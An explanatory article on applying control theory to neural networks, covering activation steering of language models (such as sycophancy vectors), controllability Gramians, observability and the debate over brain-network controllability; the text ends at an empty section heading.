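# Which behaviors of a neural network can be controlled from its internal activations

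## Activations, interventions and the question of control

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how outside inputs move a system from one condition to another. A target is *reachable* from a starting point if some permitted sequence of inputs moves the system there in the permitted number of steps. A system is *controllable* if every target in a stated set is reachable from every starting point under consideration. Engineers study reachability when they design aircraft and power grids. Neuroscientists have studied it in maps of brain wiring, and since at least 2023 researchers have studied it in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Language models are unusually well suited to this work because anyone with a copy of one can read every number it computes and overwrite any of them during a run.

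### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023 and that is still common in this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A model's *weights* are the parameters it learned in training, and they don't change with the prompt. Its *activations* are the values it computes from the weights and the prompt, so it recomputes them on every run.

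Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, so at any depth the vector equals the one it started with plus everything the layers have added since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel that layers read from and write to, and that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by writing the opposite, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. A vector that a researcher adds also persists by default, but later layers may erase it.

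Before each part of the model reads the stream, a *normalization* step rescales that part's input to a standard size. In one common version, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) notes that normalization usually acts only on the copy that the part reads, not on the stream itself. Each part therefore responds to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length, so the length of an added vector matters only relative to the length of the stream. A vector of length 1, added at right angles to the stream, turns a stream of length 10 by about six degrees and a stream of length 100 by about half a degree.

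After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score (a *logit*) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model uses the probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs again.

In some recent models, the residual stream is no longer a single plain sum of the layers' updates. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens it into several parallel streams, which the model mixes from layer to layer. In the open model Kimi K3, layers retrieve selectively from earlier layers (Kimi, 2026). Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals* that this design learns the weight of each earlier update, while an ordinary transformer gives every update a weight of 1. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-2 models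 in the experiments below all use the ordinary sum.

### One intervention in detail

An *intervention* edits a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, usually by adding a vector to the residual stream. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) computes such a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Raj started from 900 prompts, each with a sycophantic answer and an opposed one. He ran the model on each prompt once with each answer and recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the position of the answer. He then averaged the recordings for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other.

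v = (average with sycophantic answers) − (average with opposed answers)

Both sets share topic, format and grammar, so these should mostly cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. The resulting difference, v, is called a *steering vector*, and the method is called *difference of means*. On a new prompt, the researcher replaces the stream x at that layer with x + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from sycophancy.

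Raj's version, Contrastive Activation Addition, builds on a simpler method called Activation Addition. According to the summary in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition subtracted a single pair of prompts and added the result at one token position, whereas the contrastive method averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position during generation. The prompts don't have to be paired. The formula in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) uses one set of prompts showing the behavior to suppress and another showing the behavior to elicit, and the sets can differ in size.

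To measure the effect, Raj gave the model questions with two possible answers and compared the probability of the sycophantic answer with and without the intervention. Raj searched every layer to find where the intervention worked best. In Llama 2, the best layer for sycophancy was 12, counting from zero, and the best layers for six other behaviors, including refusal and hallucination, were 11 to 13. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the best layers came much later, at 17 to 19, so no single layer seems to be best for all models.

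Raj reports the strength of each push as a fraction of the typical length of the stream at that layer, because streams differ in size. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) shows why a raw coefficient can mislead. In one of its experiments, the push from a given coefficient scaled with the size of the activations, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 of a two-billion-parameter model to about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the output became incoherent. This breakdown into repetition or nonsense is called *collapse*, and it limits how strong most interventions can be in practice.

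Below that ceiling, the method has a moderate effect. Across 109 combinations of model, behavior, direction and strength, Raj's vectors shifted the probability of the targeted answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, on questions not used to build or tune them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the shift comes from the learned direction rather than from simply disturbing the stream.

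### Depth in the role of time

A *dynamical system* is anything whose next state follows by a rule from its current state and any input from outside. One example is a pair of adjoining rooms on a cold day, with a heater in the first and a thermometer in the second. The *state* is the two room temperatures, in degrees above the outside air. The *input* is the heat from the heater, the *output* is the thermometer reading, and the *time step* is, say, ten minutes. Suppose that in each step a room keeps eight tenths of its own warmth and gains one tenth of its neighbor's. If the heater warms the first room by 5 degrees and then switches off, the state goes from (5, 0) to (4, 0.5) and then to (3.25, 0.8), so the heater also warms the second room.

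A transformer fits the same scheme once the layer number takes the place of the clock.

| | Two rooms | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| State | Two temperatures | Residual stream of the last token (4,096 numbers in Llama 2) |
| Time step | Ten minutes | One layer |
| Rule | Linear, the same at every step | Nonlinear, different at every layer |
| Input | Heat | A vector added to the stream before a layer |
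| Output | Thermometer reading | A measured behavior, such as the probability of a sycophantic answer |

In symbols, xₖ₊₁ = fₖ(xₖ + uₖ), where xₖ is the state on arrival at layer k, uₖ is the input there and fₖ is everything the layer does. Steering with a fixed vector v at layer 12 means u₁₂ = αv, with no input at any other layer. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also uses the layer index as a time step, and Amo Alonso and Pavone go further by letting the input depend on the current state. Their controller estimates a feature, such as the sentiment of the text, and applies an input only when the estimate leaves a chosen range, whereas an ordinary steering vector is added whatever the state.

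The analogy leaves out two things. The first is that a language model runs on more than one time scale. Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish four, nested inside one another, and a full pass through the layers is a single step on the scale that counts generated tokens. A description in terms of depth covers only one token's pass through the layers, but *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that an intervention repeated at every new token can influence predictions throughout a response.

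Attention also complicates this, because what a layer adds to the last token's vector depends on the vectors of all the earlier tokens, so the last token's vector isn't the whole state. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, freeze the other tokens' vectors at the values they had in an unedited run and vary only the last one. This makes the state manageable, but it excludes edits to earlier tokens and ties each fₖ to one particular prompt.

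Even so, fₖ is strongly nonlinear, and most of control theory's exact results concern linear systems like the two rooms. Three mathematical tools help apply those results to fₖ. A *matrix* turns one vector into another whose entries are weighted sums of the old entries; the rule for the two rooms is a matrix with rows (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8). The *Jacobian* of a layer is the matrix of slopes that measure how much each output changes per small change in each input. A *local linear model* replaces every layer with its Jacobian, computed at the states from one particular run, to predict the effects of small pushes around that run.

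In Llama 2, a single layer's Jacobian has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, nearly 17 million. Nettasinghe and Joseph estimate the parts they need by pushing the state slightly up and down and comparing the results. Their local models predict the effects of small pushes in GPT-2-large very well, but the construction doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for large pushes.

Neuroscientists faced the question of control before language model researchers did. A *connectome* is a map of the connections in a nervous system, drawn synapse by synapse for a small worm and as bundles of fibers between regions for a human brain. It shows which parts connect, but not what activity will follow when an electrode stimulates one of them, so the people who study connectomes took up control theory. If one treats the map as a matrix and decides where inputs may enter, control theory provides a way to calculate which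 patterns of activity are reachable and, through a matrix called the controllability Gramian, how much effort each would take. Language model researchers have the exact weights of their networks, which is a far better map than any neuroscientist has of a brain, but they still can't tell just by inspecting them what changing the activations at layer 12 will do.

### The question in three parts

With these pieces the question takes a definite form: *given a set of permitted edits, a limit on their size and a starting prompt, which behaviors can an intervention produce?*

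"Behavior" also needs a definition. *RealControlBench* (2026) defines it as a *readout*, a single number computed from the model's output distribution, such as the log-odds of the tokens that would begin a refusal. An intervention produces the behavior if it moves this number past a threshold. For example, the number could be the probability of a sycophantic answer, and the threshold could be ten percentage points above the unedited model's probability. Whether an intervention can move the number past that threshold depends on all three conditions, and Raj's experiments vary each of them.

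Whether a behavior can be controlled depends on which edits are permitted. If the editor may use the learned sycophancy vector, ten points is a realistic target. If the editor may only add a random vector of the same length, that target is out of reach in practice, judging by how little effect Raj's random controls had. The permitted layer matters just as much. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, steering toward factual concepts had no effect at the middle layer, even though the concepts were present in the activations there, but worked much better at a later layer. Testing only the middle layer would have wrongly suggested that those concepts couldn't be steered.

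The same edit can have a weaker effect on a different kind of prompt. Raj built sycophancy vectors from political questions and tested them on questions about natural language processing, and vice versa, keeping layer and strength fixed. Most interventions still shifted behavior in the intended direction, but in the nine cases with a clear effect in the original domain, the median intervention kept only 46.5% of that effect in the new one. At that rate, an effect of exactly ten points would shrink to less than five, and the behavior would no longer count as controllable. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports more generally that effectiveness varies with the concept, the dataset and even the prompt template.

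The limit on size is the hardest of the three to set, since nobody has a natural unit for it. Raj sets it indirectly, by capping how much accuracy the model may lose on three standard multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. This is a reasonable stand-in, because in a separate check, the model's errors at predicting ordinary text rose closely with the relative length of the push (a rank correlation of 0.82). With a permitted loss of one percentage point, Raj found no usable push in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction. With three points, only one combination had none, and with five, all had at least one.

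The increase in the number of pushes that pass when the limit is loosened from one point to three probably overstates how much the models' behavior differs between the two limits. Raj required the pessimistic end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, and on tests of roughly 1,500 questions, the uncertainty from sampling noise alone can be as large as one point. Some of the 32 pushes may therefore do no real harm. However, only nine of the 24 pushes that passed the one-point limit remained both effective and harmless on new questions, compared with 40 of the 55 that passed at three points.

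## Reachable states, the controllability Gramian and control energy

For linear systems, control theory has exact answers to two questions: which states can an input reach, and how hard must it push? The standard form of such a system is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The matrix A maps the state x from one step to the next, and B determines how the input u affects the next state. Steering a transformer by adding a multiple of a fixed vector v to the residual stream before a layer corresponds to B = Av, because the layer transforms the added vector along with the existing state.

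A small system can show all the main ideas. Let A have rows (0.9, 0) and (0.5, 0.1), let B = (1, 0), and allow two steps. This is a variant of the two rooms in which the heater in the first room can also cool, air flows only from the first room into the second, and the second room is small and drafty. In each step, the first room keeps nine tenths of its warmth. The second keeps one tenth, but gains half a degree for every degree the first is above outside temperature. This factor of 0.5 is the *coupling* between the rooms. Both rooms start at outside temperature, which is the state (0, 0).

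### Reachable states and controllable systems

After two steps from rest, the first room is at 0.9u(0) + u(1) and the second is at 0.5u(0). To reach (1, 0), the operator waits one step and then heats by 1. Reaching (0, 1) takes larger inputs. The operator heats by 2 in the first step, which would leave the rooms at 1.8 and 1 after the second, so the operator also cools the first room by 1.8 in the second step. Inputs of 2b and then a − 1.8b reach any target (a, b), so every state is reachable from rest in two steps. In one step, only states of the form (a, 0) are reachable. *Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* (2018) points out that a discrete-time system can fail to be controllable just because the time allowed is too short.

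If the rooms don't start at rest, their temperatures also change without any input. From (1, 1) with the heater off, they would reach (0.81, 0.51) after two steps. The inputs only have to supply the difference between that point and the target. So if every state is reachable from rest, every state is reachable from every other state, and the system is controllable. This is why most of the theory deals only with starts from rest.

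Some textbooks use "controllable" more narrowly. The textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* calls a state reachable if an input can drive the system from zero to it, and controllable if an input can drive the system from it to zero. In its example, the system x(t+1) = 0, every state goes to zero in one step, so every state is controllable. But the input has no effect, so only zero is reachable. The two properties are equivalent when A is invertible, as it is for the rooms.

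The energy needed to reach a state can still differ enormously from the energy needed to return from it. If we measure energy as the sum of the squared inputs, going from rest to (0, 1) in two steps takes 7.24, while going back takes 0.0007 because the second room loses nearly all its warmth without any input. *Minimum energy control for complex networks* (2016) therefore uses separate matrices for the two directions and argues that a fair estimate of the energy needed to move between two arbitrary states has to consider both.

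### Kalman's rank test

Working out the inputs by hand is practical for two rooms but not for thousands of coordinates. The general test starts from the fact that the final state is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with the inputs as weights. For the rooms,

x(2) = B u(1) + AB u(0)

A system whose state has n numbers gets n such blocks in n steps: B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. Side by side, they form the *controllability matrix*, whose *rank* is the number of independent directions among its columns. Under the Kalman test, given in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963), the system is controllable if and only if this rank is n. Further steps add no new directions because Aⁿ is a weighted sum of lower powers of A.

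For the rooms, the columns are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.5). They point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. If someone seals the passage between the rooms, the coupling becomes 0 and the columns become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0). The rank drops to 1, and no input can warm the second room.

A system can fail the test even if the input affects every coordinate. Lall's Stanford lecture slides, *Controllability and state transfer*, give an example in which two coordinates swap values at every step and both receive the same input. Both columns of the controllability matrix are (1, 1), so a system starting from rest always has equal coordinates and can reach (1, 1) but not (1, 0). Lall's physical example is a pair of equal masses joined by a spring, where the only input is the tension between them. That force can pull the masses together or push them apart, but it can't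 move their center of mass.

The main weakness of the rank test is that its result is only yes or no, which is the same for a coupling of 0.5 as for a coupling of one billionth. Liu and Barabási (2016) explain in *Control Principles of Complex Networks* that the test is also hard to carry out on a large system, because the later columns of the controllability matrix contain high powers of A, whose entries can be extremely large or small, so rounding errors can change the computed rank.

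### The Gramian and the cost of a state

*Control energy* is the sum of the squared inputs, u(0)² + u(1)² + …. The least energy needed to reach a state from rest is a graded measure of how hard that state is to reach. With two steps and one heater, only one pair of inputs reaches each target. With more steps, many input sequences reach it, and a simple formula gives the one that uses the least energy.

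Let K be the matrix with columns B, AB, …, Aᵀ⁻¹B for a horizon of T steps (the T in this exponent is a number of steps), and let **u** be the list of inputs, latest first. The inputs must satisfy x = K**u**. Among all solutions, the one with the smallest sum of squares is **u** = K′(KK′)⁻¹x, where the prime means the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The matrix in the middle is the *controllability Gramian*:

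W = KK′ = BB′ + ABB′A′ + … = the sum of AⁱBB′(A′)ⁱ for i from 0 to T − 1

Substituting the cheapest inputs into the sum of squares gives the minimum energy:

E = x′W⁻¹x

For the rooms, W has rows (1.81, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1.8) and (−1.8, 7.24). The diagonal of the inverse gives the energy needed to move each coordinate to 1 while leaving the others at 0, as *The Frequency Response of Networks as Open Systems* (2025) notes for continuous-time systems. Reaching (1, 0) takes an energy of 1, and reaching (0, 1) takes 7.24, which is 2² + 1.8².

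Weakening the coupling shows what the rank test misses.

| Coupling | Rank | Inputs that reach (0, 1) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2, then −1.8 | 7.24 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 20, then −18 | 724 |
| 0 | 1 | None | Unreachable |

A coupling ten times weaker requires inputs ten times larger, so the energy rises a hundredfold. The rank doesn't change until the coupling is exactly zero.

The *eigenvectors* of W are the directions that W stretches or shrinks without turning, and the *eigenvalues* are the stretch factors. Reaching a state of length 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes a control energy of at least 1/λ, so states along directions with larger eigenvalues take less energy to reach. If the eigenvalue is zero, no input can produce a state in that direction.

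In the example, the eigenvalues are about 1.93 and 0.13. The state of length 1 that takes the least energy to reach is roughly (0.97, 0.26), which takes 0.52. It takes less than (1, 0) because some heat flows into the second room anyway, and the operator doesn't have to prevent that. The state that takes the most is roughly (−0.26, 0.97), at 7.72, because the second room must be warm while the first is colder than the outside air. The states reachable with one unit of energy or less fill an ellipse that extends 1.39 from its center in the direction that takes the least energy and 0.36 in the direction that takes the most.

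In larger systems, the energy needed can differ far more between directions. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, consider a chain of nodes in which each node passes half its value to the next and keeps nothing, with an input only at the first. The chain passes the rank test at any length. However, setting the last of ten nodes to 1 takes an input of 512 and an energy of about 262,000, and with 20 nodes the energy is about 275 billion. Because a system can be controllable in theory but need impractically large inputs, Pasqualetti and colleagues judge a network by its Gramian's smallest eigenvalue, which determines the most energy that reaching any state of a given size can require.

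Other researchers use the trace of W, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is easier to work with. The trace is at best a rough guide to the average energy needed, though *Minimum energy control for complex networks* and *Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* both describe the two as inversely proportional. When the coupling between the rooms falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the trace falls only from 2.06 to 1.81, but the average energy needed to reach a randomly chosen state of length 1 rises from 4.12 to 362.5. The trace mostly reflects the directions that take little energy to reach, while the average energy mostly reflects those that take a lot. Pasqualetti and colleagues warn that choosing inputs to maximize the trace doesn't guarantee that the system will be controllable.

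Allowing more steps can reduce the energy needed to reach a state. Lall describes this as using less energy to get somewhere "more leisurely". An operator with three steps instead of two can reach (0, 1) with an energy of 4.91, and the minimum falls toward 3.28 as the number of steps grows. Extra steps never raise the minimum, because the operator can wait and then use the shorter plan.

### Setting a measurement instead of a state

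Often the operator cares about a measurement and not about the whole state. Suppose the only thing that matters is the temperature of the second room. In symbols, the output is y = cx with c = (0, 1). *Output controllability* is the ability to bring the output to any chosen value, whatever happens to the rest of the state. For a single output, the minimum energy is

E = y²/(cWc′)

If cWc′ is zero, no input can move the output from its value at rest. With several outputs, c becomes a matrix with one row per output, and the outputs can take any combination of values if cWc′ is invertible.

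In the example, cWc′ is 0.25, so setting the second room to 1 takes a control energy of 4. The operator heats by 2 in the first step and does nothing in the second, and the rooms end at (1.8, 1). Reaching (0, 1) takes 7.24 because the operator uses another 3.24 to cool the first room, and this cooling does not affect the output at that step.

The state that takes less energy to reach is also easier to maintain. *Controllability and Observability* stresses that being able to reach a state doesn't mean being able to stay there, which requires an input that makes the next state equal to the current one. An input of 0.18 per step keeps the system at (1.8, 1), but no input can keep it at (0, 1), because the first room has no warmth to pass on and the second falls to 0.1 in the next step.

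A system can be output controllable without being controllable. In Lall's example with the two coordinates that trade values, an input can set either coordinate to any number but can't set the two to different numbers. The reverse is also possible. If two thermometers hang in the same spot, no input can make their readings differ, even if the state of the rooms is fully controllable. A model's behavior is a readout, so output controllability bears more directly than state controllability on which behaviors an intervention can produce.

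### Observability as the mirror image

*Observability* is how well an observer can determine the state from measurements. Suppose the heater is off, the thermometer is in the second room, and the rooms start at an unknown state (p, q). The first reading is q and the second is 0.5p + 0.1q. An observer can work out p and q from these readings, so the system is observable. If the thermometer is in the first room instead, the readings are p and 0.9p. The second room never influences them, so an observer can't work out q from any number of readings.

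The test mirrors Kalman's rank test, but it stacks the rows c, cA and so on up to cAⁿ⁻¹ in place of the columns B, AB and so on. The system is observable if the resulting matrix has rank n. The *observability Gramian* M is the sum of (A′)ⁱc′cAⁱ over the steps, and x′Mx is the sum of the squared readings that follow from starting at x. With the thermometer in the second room, M has rows (0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 1.01). Starting with one degree of warmth in the first room therefore gives squared readings that sum to 0.25, while one degree in the second gives 1.01. A direction with a small eigenvalue of M has only a faint effect on the readings, which measurement noise can easily hide.

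If we replace A with its transpose and B with the transpose of c, the new system's controllability Gramian equals the old system's observability Gramian. Any theorem about controllability can therefore be turned into one about observability. But within a given system, how easily a state can be reached is a poor guide to how easily it can be observed. In the example, the first room takes less energy to warm than the second but gives a fainter signal.

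Kalman proved that any linear system has coordinates that fall into four groups, according to whether they are controllable and whether they are observable. The rooms can produce all four combinations.

| Coupling | Thermometer | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Second room | Controllable, observable | Controllable, observable |
| 0.5 | First room | Controllable, observable | Controllable, unobservable |
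| 0 | Second room | Controllable, unobservable | Uncontrollable, observable |
| 0 | First room | Controllable, observable | Uncontrollable, unobservable |

Kalman's main result was that experiments that start a system from rest, apply inputs and record outputs can identify only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. One of Kalman's examples is a circuit with an inductor and a capacitor of matched sizes. Started from rest, the circuit draws current exactly as a resistor would, so these experiments can't reveal the magnetic flux in the inductor or the charge on the capacitor. The applied voltage changes one combination of flux and charge, but that combination doesn't affect the current. A second combination would affect the current if it weren't zero, but it stays at zero because the voltage can't change it.

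An internal quantity can matter even if it never appears in a system's output. Lall's *Kalman canonical form* describes a system in which the input starts such a quantity growing exponentially. Someone watching only the output would have no warning until the quantity grew so large that the linear description broke down.

The four groups, like the rank test, make only yes-or-no distinctions. *Hankel singular values* are the graded version. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WM, the product of the two Gramians, and a direction has a large value only if inputs can reach it with little energy and it strongly affects the output. Engineers simplify models by discarding the directions with the smallest values. The standard definition lets the number of steps grow without limit, but two steps are enough to show the idea. With the thermometer in the second room, the values are 0.81 and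 0.31. If the coupling falls to 0.05, both shrink tenfold. If it falls to 0, both are zero because the heater can't affect the thermometer, even though the heater still warms the first room easily and the thermometer still reads the second room clearly.

### The assumptions behind the formulas

These results are exact only for linear systems. If the rooms are linear, doubling the target doubles the inputs and quadruples the energy, however large the target. Real systems usually behave this way only for small changes. Liu and Barabási use the example of balancing a stick on one's palm. The force that tips the stick over depends on the sine of its angle from vertical, and the linear model replaces the sine with the angle. At 10 degrees this overstates gravity's effect by half a percent, and at 60 degrees by about 21 percent, so calculations for a nearly upright stick are of little use for one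 that has almost fallen.

Liu and Barabási also describe a rocket that gets lighter as it burns fuel. A linear model built around its planned flight has a different A at every moment. A local linear model of a transformer similarly has a different A at each layer, so its Gramian contains products of the layers' Jacobians instead of powers of a single matrix.

The formulas also assume that A and B are known. If the true coupling between the rooms is 0.4, the inputs calculated for 0.5 leave the second room at 0.8 instead of 1. Liu and Barabási write that for most complex systems, researchers lack an accurate map of the connections, a description of the dynamics or the values of the parameters. In 2016 the available maps of protein interactions in human cells covered less than 20 percent of the potential interactions. Language models are an exception because all their weights can be read.

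The rank test puts no limit on the size of the inputs. Suppose the heater can add or remove at most 5 degrees per step. With a coupling of 0.5, the inputs 2 and −1.8 are well within that limit. With a coupling of 0.05, the second room can't get above 0.25 degrees in two steps, so the system can't reach (0, 1) in that time even though the rank is still 2. A limit on each input gives a different set of reachable states from a limit on total energy.

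The last assumption, that the coordinates share a common unit, is the easiest to overlook, but comparing the energy required in different directions depends on it. Suppose the operator starts recording the second room in tenths of a degree and keeps whole degrees for the first. The rooms haven't changed, but the coupling is now 5 and W has rows (1.81, 4.5) and (4.5, 25). The target (0, 1) now means a tenth of a degree and requires an energy of 0.0724, while (1, 0) still requires 1. The second coordinate therefore now appears easier to move than the first, when before it appeared harder. Warming the second room by a full degree is now the target (0, 10), and it still takes an energy of 7.24.

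The energy needed to reach a particular physical condition therefore doesn't depend on the units of the state, but changing the units can change the eigenvalues of W and the ranking of directions from easy to hard. Kalman showed that controllability and observability don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The Hankel singular values don't either, because a change of units that enlarges a direction in W shrinks it in M. Room temperatures can all be measured in degrees, but the entries of the residual stream have no natural common unit. Normalization multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, so a change of 1 in one entry may matter much more to the next layer than a change of 1 in another.

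## Control energy in brain networks and the dispute over it

In 2015, neuroscientists applied the controllability Gramian to maps of the human brain and concluded that, in theory, a single region could steer all the others. They based this conclusion on a value of about 2.5 × 10⁻²³, and researchers argued for several years about what such a small value means. Most of their arguments apply to any large network, including a language model.

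### From a brain scan to a matrix

Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015), in *Controllability of structural brain networks*, scanned eight healthy adults three times each with a form of diffusion imaging, which measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibers than across them, so software can trace the fibers' likely routes, called *streamlines*. The researchers traced 100,000 streamlines per person, divided the brain into 234 regions and counted the streamlines joining each pair. They scaled the counts down so that activity in the model would fade instead of growing without limit, and used the scaled counts as the entries of A.

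The state is the level of activity in each region. At every step, a region's new activity is a weighted sum of its neighbors' previous activity, not its own. The weight matrix A is symmetric because diffusion imaging doesn't show which way a fiber carries signals. The input enters one region at a time, so B has a 1 for that region and zeros elsewhere. Each of the 234 regions therefore has its own Gramian, summed over infinitely many steps.

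To compare the regions, Gu and colleagues gave each one several scores, of which two became widely used. *Average controllability* is the trace of the region's Gramian. *Modal controllability* is based on the *modes* of A, which are patterns of activity that keep their shape while shrinking by a fixed factor at each step. If λⱼ is the factor for mode j and vᵢⱼ is the weight of region i in that mode, the formulas, as Papallo, De Rosa and colleagues (2025) give them in *Network control theory applied to the human connectome*, are

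average controllability of region i = the sum over j of vᵢⱼ²/(1 − λⱼ²)

modal controllability of region i = the sum over j of (1 − λⱼ²)vᵢⱼ²

Average controllability gives the most weight to modes that fade slowly, and Gu and colleagues interpreted it as a region's ability to move the brain into many easily reached states. Modal controllability gives the most weight to modes that fade quickly, and they interpreted it as a region's ability to move the brain into states that take a lot of energy to reach.

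Average controllability was highest in hubs, the regions with the most streamlines (a rank correlation of 0.91 with total connection strength), and modal controllability was highest in weakly connected regions (a correlation of −0.99). The correlations were almost the same in a separate group of 85 adults and in a map of 95 areas of the macaque brain. The hubs lay disproportionately in the default mode system, which is active at rest, and many of the regions with high modal controllability lay in systems used for demanding tasks. Gu and colleagues suggested that, because of their wiring, hubs help the brain move smoothly between easy functions and weakly connected regions help it switch to difficult ones.

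Much of the pattern follows from algebra, however. For a symmetric A, the sum over j of λⱼ²vᵢⱼ² is simply the sum of the squares of region i's connection weights. If we call that sum sᵢ, then

modal controllability = 1 − sᵢ

average controllability = 1 + sᵢ + contributions from longer routes that start and end at the region

A region with two connections, of weights 0.1 and 0.2, has sᵢ = 0.05, so its modal controllability is 0.95 and its average controllability is at least 1.05. Weakly connected regions have high modal controllability in any symmetric network, so the −0.99 is not a finding about brains, although the location of the weakly connected regions may be.

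### Why the trace replaced the average energy

The name "average controllability" suggests the average energy needed to reach a state, which is the trace of W⁻¹ divided by the number of regions, n. Gu and colleagues used the trace of W instead and gave two reasons. One was practical: some eigenvalues of W were so close to zero that they couldn't compute the inverse accurately. The other was the supposed inverse proportionality between the two traces, which failed in the example of the two rooms. What Pasqualetti and colleagues give in their 2013 paper is only an inequality:

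(trace of W⁻¹)/n ≥ n/(trace of W)

The right-hand side is only a lower bound on the average energy, and it can be far below the true value. In the brain networks, the largest eigenvalue of W was always at least 1, so the trace was also at least 1 and the bound was at most 234. But if the smallest eigenvalue really was 2.5 × 10⁻²³, the average energy was at least 1.7 × 10²⁰.

The trace of W is the squared activity, summed over all regions and steps, that follows a single pulse of size 1 to the stimulated region. A pulse to a region with high average controllability produces a strong response across the network, but that doesn't mean an operator can produce whichever response they want from that region.

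### A number too small to compute

Gu and colleagues judged whether a region could control the whole brain by the smallest eigenvalue of its Gramian. These eigenvalues averaged 2.5 × 10⁻²³, with a standard deviation of 4.8 × 10⁻²³. All were above zero, so the researchers called the brain theoretically controllable from a single region, but the values were so small that they also called it extremely hard to control that way in practice. Reaching the most difficult state of length 1 would take an energy of about 4 × 10²², or inputs with a combined size about 200 billion times that of the target. Only the rough order of magnitude of the eigenvalues was reproducible across scanning sessions.

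Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, objected that nobody could tell such values from zero. They repeated the analysis on four public datasets with 66 to 264 regions and found no region whose smallest eigenvalue was reliably above zero. They concluded that there was no numerical evidence that one region can control the brain, even in theory. Even if the published value was right, the energy required would be near 10²³, so the system wouldn't be controllable in practice.

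The numerical objection is sound. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits. When the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is 1 or more, rounding errors in the computed eigenvalues are typically around 10⁻¹⁶, which is millions of times larger than 2.5 × 10⁻²³. The true value of a computed eigenvalue of 2.5 × 10⁻²³ could easily be zero, or a thousand times larger or smaller.

Tu and colleagues also counted how many regions had to receive inputs before the network became controllable by their numerical standard. In the dataset with 110 regions, 29 to 31 had to receive them. Adding the best-connected regions first, the worst-connected first or regions in random order made little difference. In the other three datasets, 16 to 25 percent of regions had to receive inputs.

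### How energy grows when few nodes control many

The tiny eigenvalues were predictable. Pasqualetti and colleagues had already proved that, in a stable symmetric network with a fixed number of inputs, the energy needed to reach the most difficult state grows at least exponentially with the number of nodes. The chain of nodes described earlier is a simple example, but the theorem also applies to dense networks.

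The proof depends on counting directions. Suppose m of n nodes receive inputs. Each step of input history adds m columns to the controllability matrix, so after k steps there are only km columns. As long as km is less than n, at least one direction in the state space is at right angles to all of them. Inputs can move the state in that direction only through later columns, which have passed through A at least k times. If the largest eigenvalue of A has size λ, each pass shrinks a column to at most λ times its former length. Adding up the squares of what remains gives

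smallest eigenvalue of W ≤ λ²ᵏ/(1 − λ²), where k = n/m, rounded up, minus 1

The energy needed to reach the most difficult state is at least the reciprocal of the right-hand side. For a network of 234 nodes with λ = 0.9, this lower bound falls very quickly as more nodes receive their own inputs.

| Nodes receiving inputs | Minimum energy for the most difficult state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 | 8 × 10⁹ |
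| 5 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 24 |

The true energies may be much higher, since the bound uses only the largest eigenvalue of A and ignores where the inputs are. But the bound still shows that the number of inputs has to grow in proportion to the number of nodes to keep the energy below a fixed limit as a symmetric network grows. Pasqualetti and colleagues also show that proportional growth can be enough. If a network consists of weakly linked clusters, and the inputs include every node on a boundary between clusters, the energy can stay below a fixed limit however many clusters there are.

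Two of this theorem's three authors later took opposite sides in the dispute about the brain. Fabio Pasqualetti co-wrote the 2015 study, and Sandro Zampieri co-wrote the objection to it.

### The reply and the rejoinder

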